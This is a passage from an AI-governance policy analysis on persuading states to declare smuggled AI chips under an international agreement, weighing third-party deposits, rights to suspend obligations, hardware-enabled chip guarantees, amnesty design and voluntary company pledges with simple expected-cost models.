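The exchange therefore has to continue after the last batch. Regular updates to the register and continuing trade would give the exporter something to lose if it broke its promise later. Each step also needs a date. Some blame the failure of a 1994 deal with North Korea on how slowly the United States built the reactors it had promised, although North Korea also cheated.

Small steps take time, and hidden chips can keep running in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips. One answer is to separate the information needed to prevent dangerous training from the information that incriminates people. Inspectors could seal all 6,000 chips in a monitored building at the start and read their serial numbers in batches later.

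### Benefits held by a third party

The exporter could put money at risk to back its promise. Suppose it deposits 20 with a third party, which pays the money to the state if anyone punishes it for its declaration. Punishment would then cost the state 80 instead of 100. Staying silent still has an expected cost of 30, so declaring is better if

15 + 80q < 30,

which gives a limit of about 19 per cent. That would be enough to cover the 17 per cent risk without any improvement in detection, as long as the state also received the deposit when a panel had wrongly found it in breach.

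In Pauly's terms, this deposit is a "hand-tying" signal, since the exporter loses it only if it later breaks its word. But the custodian has to resist pressure from the exporter, as Qatar failed to do when it held Iran's money. Several custodians in different countries could each hold a share, with instructions that leave them no discretion. The parties might also disagree about whether a new penalty was imposed because of the declaration. They would have less to argue about if the deposit paid out for every new restriction on chips, whatever the stated reason, but the exporter would then have to pay even when it had a good reason to act.

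Computing power could serve the same purpose. MIRI wants to attract members by giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. If some of those clusters were in neutral countries, the exporter would find it harder to cut off a member's access on its own.

### A right to suspend restraint

A participant could also respond to a wrongful penalty by suspending some of its own obligations. Under a similar World Trade Organization rule, a government that wins a case can get permission to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value if the loser does not comply with the ruling.

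The MIRI draft makes it much harder for a wrongly punished state to leave. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council controls or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure might lead other states to restart the race. This is a sensible precaution against a state that wants to build superintelligence, but it is harsh on one that honoured the agreement when others didn't.

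A right to resume large training runs would be dangerous, and a state might provoke a penalty to use that right. Participants could instead suspend obligations that matter to the punisher but have little effect on AI safety. For example, China might withdraw a guarantee of rare earth supplies. A small state may have nothing comparable to withhold, so the agreement could let other members act on its behalf.

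### Chips that verify or enforce the rules

Hardware could enforce part of a promise. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees examines how governments could use a proposed device for AI chips. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a secure processor. The processor could prove what work the chip had done, or stop the chip from doing certain work in future.

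| Set-up | What the device does | Who could use it to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proves facts about the chip's work | Nobody, so states would have to punish by other means |
| Agreed rules | Blocks work that breaks the rules | Nobody, unless the required states sign new rules |
| Operating licences | Shuts the chip down when its licence expires | Whoever can refuse to renew the licence |

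The second set-up would partly bind a would-be punisher. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring each of a small group of major states to sign any change to the rules, so the exporter couldn't by itself impose new restrictions on another state's chips. Each version of the rules would expire after a few months, to make everyone install the next one. If the group couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so that a single state couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

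Licences could have a similar safeguard. If a chip needed a licence from only one of several major states, it would keep working unless all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie also propose a guaranteed minimum, such as unrestricted use of small clusters, which they compare to a bill of rights. They admit that this minimum would be hard to provide with early versions of the technology.

The hardware can bind the punisher only when the punishment works through the chips themselves, so it would not stop the exporter from refusing to sell new chips, sanctioning banks or bombing a data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect states in an agreement based on verification alone to retaliate through other channels, and the declaring state has most reason to fear those.

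Chips with built-in rules could even leave a wronged state worse off, because they would keep enforcing its limits after others had broken their promises. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, since one side could respond at once if the other cheated.

They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A power that secretly breaks the agreement starts a race, so it keeps its word if

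W(1 − d)w < 1.

Here W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, each side should keep the agreement as long as w is below 74 per cent.

The model leaves out wrongful punishment. If fear of being wrongly punished reduced the value of staying in the agreement from 1 to 0.9, the limit would fall from 74 to about 67 per cent. Promises not to punish may therefore help keep powerful members in an agreement as well as persuade others to disclose.

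Governments could also give each other the power to switch chips off. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could each install a switch in the other's clusters. This would give a state that depends on imported chips a rare way to retaliate. But if one side found a way to disable the switches in its own clusters, it could shut down the other's chips without fearing the same in return.

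Each side would also worry about hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie warn that whoever designs a licence mechanism could leave in a flaw that lets them restrict someone else's chips. They suggest designing the hardware jointly, or fitting each device with two processors from rival blocs and locking it if their outputs disagree.

The 6,000 smuggled chips have no such device. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips, then recall some of them and add the hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that suitable security would take two to five years to develop. Once chips had that security, licences could help honest owners who lost some of their chips. The issuing states could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, which would give rivals less reason to suspect a secret data centre.

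### Three hard cases

The protections above may work well in normal times but fail under pressure. The table shows how three events could affect the state. It assumes that separate penalties, the domestic law and the ally's promise are all in place, and it includes the 3 per cent chance of a false finding. Better detection has raised the limit to 25 per cent.

| Event | Assumed effect on the chance of punishment | Total risk if it happens |
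|---|---|---|
| A hostile president takes office | President rises from 5 to 15% | 26% |
| The state has 60,000 smuggled chips instead of 6,000 | Legislature rises from 5 to 25% | 34% |
| A crisis begins over hacking | President rises to 20%, legislature and ally to 10% each | 37% |

All three risks are above the limit, but the state has to decide before it knows whether a hostile president or a crisis is coming. Its overall risk is about 21 per cent if it thinks there is an even chance of a hostile president, and about the same if it instead thinks there is a one in five chance of a crisis. It should still declare its chips in either case.

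A state with a large disclosure to make, by contrast, already knows how many chips it has hidden, so it faces the full 34 per cent and stays silent. The promise is therefore least likely to persuade the states that have hidden the most chips.

Capping the amnesty at, say, 10,000 chips would make this worse, since a state with 60,000 would declare 10,000 and hide the rest. The state could instead tell a neutral body which of a few broad ranges its number of smuggled chips falls in. The exporter's president and legislature would then approve the amnesty for that range before anyone read the details. If this reduced the chance that the legislature would punish the state to 10 per cent, the total risk would be about 21 per cent. But the state would have to reveal its range before the amnesty was approved, and the legislature might refuse to approve it.

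Part of the risk from a change of government comes from how long the promise must last. If the three actors each have a 5 per cent chance of punishing in every four-year presidential term, the chance that at least one does so over two terms is about 26 per cent, even without false findings. The domestic law helps because a new president can't cancel it alone. The danger may also fade as the chips become obsolete and officials lose interest in how they arrived.

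In a crisis over hacking, the exporter could still use penalties that the agreement had not reserved, such as tariffs or expelling diplomats. The law could also require officials to tell the legislature, before imposing any new chip restriction, whether it would break the earlier promise. This safeguard is modest, but it would make officials consider the promise. President Obama's senior advisers never discussed the bargain with Libya when they debated intervening there.

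The agreement might also need an emergency exception, since the exporter would have a strong case for acting if the hacking were running on the declared chips. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An emergency penalty could follow the same rule. In a war, the exporter would probably break the promise whatever the agreement allowed.

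### Do assurances weaken threats?

Some of these measures would make threats less believable. If an agreement required every member of a large council to approve any penalty, the chance of punishing an honest state might fall from 17 to 12 per cent, but the chance of punishing a silent one might also fall from 30 to 22 per cent. The limit for disclosure would then fall from 15 to 7 per cent, and the state would have less reason to declare its chips.

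Negotiators can preserve much of the threat of sanctions by protecting only states that comply. For example, a law could forbid sanctions over smuggled chips only against states with complete registers, which would leave the threat intact against states that don't declare their chips. Abolishing these sanctions entirely would weaken the threat against everyone.

An exporter that offers protection may still look weak, and the state may conclude that staying silent is safer than it had thought. Pauly acknowledges that inducements can reveal a lack of resolve, but says scholars generally find that inducements improve the prospects of diplomacy. The exporter could reduce this risk by announcing the amnesty together with better searches.

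### Does an amnesty reward cheating?

A state that obeyed the export rules may have fewer chips than one that smuggled them. If the smuggling state can declare its chips and keep them, the state that obeyed has a fair complaint. The exporter could address it by subtracting the 6,000 smuggled chips from the number that the smuggling state may buy in future.

Penalties of this kind reduce the incentive to disclose. If losing future purchases made the state worse off by another 3, its limit would fall from 15 to 12 per cent, and it would no longer accept the 14 per cent risk. With better detection the limit would be 22 per cent, so the exporter would have more room to be stricter.

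Future smuggling is the more serious worry. Suppose a trader would gain 20 from a new shipment but faces a 30 per cent chance of a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 30, so the trader does not smuggle. If the trader believes another free amnesty is more than one-third likely, the expected penalty falls below 20 and smuggling pays. If each amnesty carried a fee of 15, smuggling would pay only if the trader thought another amnesty was more than two-thirds likely.

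Cartel leniency seems to reduce violations on balance, but the American programme limits it by excluding ringleaders. The amnesty for chips should also be limited, with a fixed cut-off date, a fee and a promise from governments never to repeat it. Traders may doubt that promise, because a government that finds another large stock of hidden chips will be tempted to offer a second amnesty. Tracking new chips would therefore do more to discourage smuggling than the promise would.

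If refusing an amnesty leaves 6,000 chips hidden, the exporter has upheld its rules but doesn't know what the chips are being used to train. For an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI, that seems worse than letting some smugglers escape punishment.

### What voluntary pledges can use

Companies can't give one another immunity from prosecutors or restore government sanctions. They can use some of the other measures in contracts.

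| Measure | How a company pledge could use it |
|---|---|
| Separate penalties | A contract says who may read an evaluator's findings and for what purpose |
| Window for disclosure | Chip and cloud suppliers promise not to drop a customer over incidents it reports by a set date |
| Small steps | Companies open one project to evaluators, then add others |
| Deposit | An evaluator lodges money that it loses if it leaks findings |
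| Automatic ending | A company's pause lapses after 90 days unless it chooses to renew it |
| Right to suspend | A company may withdraw access if someone misuses the findings |

Companies would face less antitrust risk by coordinating evaluators' access than by making their own pauses depend on what their rivals do.

Verifiable chips could help before there is any treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that companies could use them to prove facts about how they trained and tested a model, which might reduce the pressure on rivals to cut corners. If the chips were scarce, a company could reserve them for testing the finished model. It could also program the chips to enforce a commitment for a limited time.

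Scher and colleagues sketch a path towards a treaty in which the United States and China first exchange confidential information each year, including the locations and capacities of data centres, but they don't specify what each side may do with it. The two governments could add a one-sentence promise to their new channel for reporting AI incidents, forbidding either side to use a report as grounds for new chip controls. The promise would not be legally binding, but each side could see whether the other had kept it.

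A participant that faces no punishment for silence can accept little risk of a broken promise. If it gains 18 from sharing information and gives up 15, it should take part only if the chance of losing 100 to punishment is below 3 per cent. If it shares less sensitive information, and so gains 10 but gives up only 2, it can accept a risk of up to 8 per cent. Reports of failed safety tests would therefore be a more realistic start than a full register of chips.
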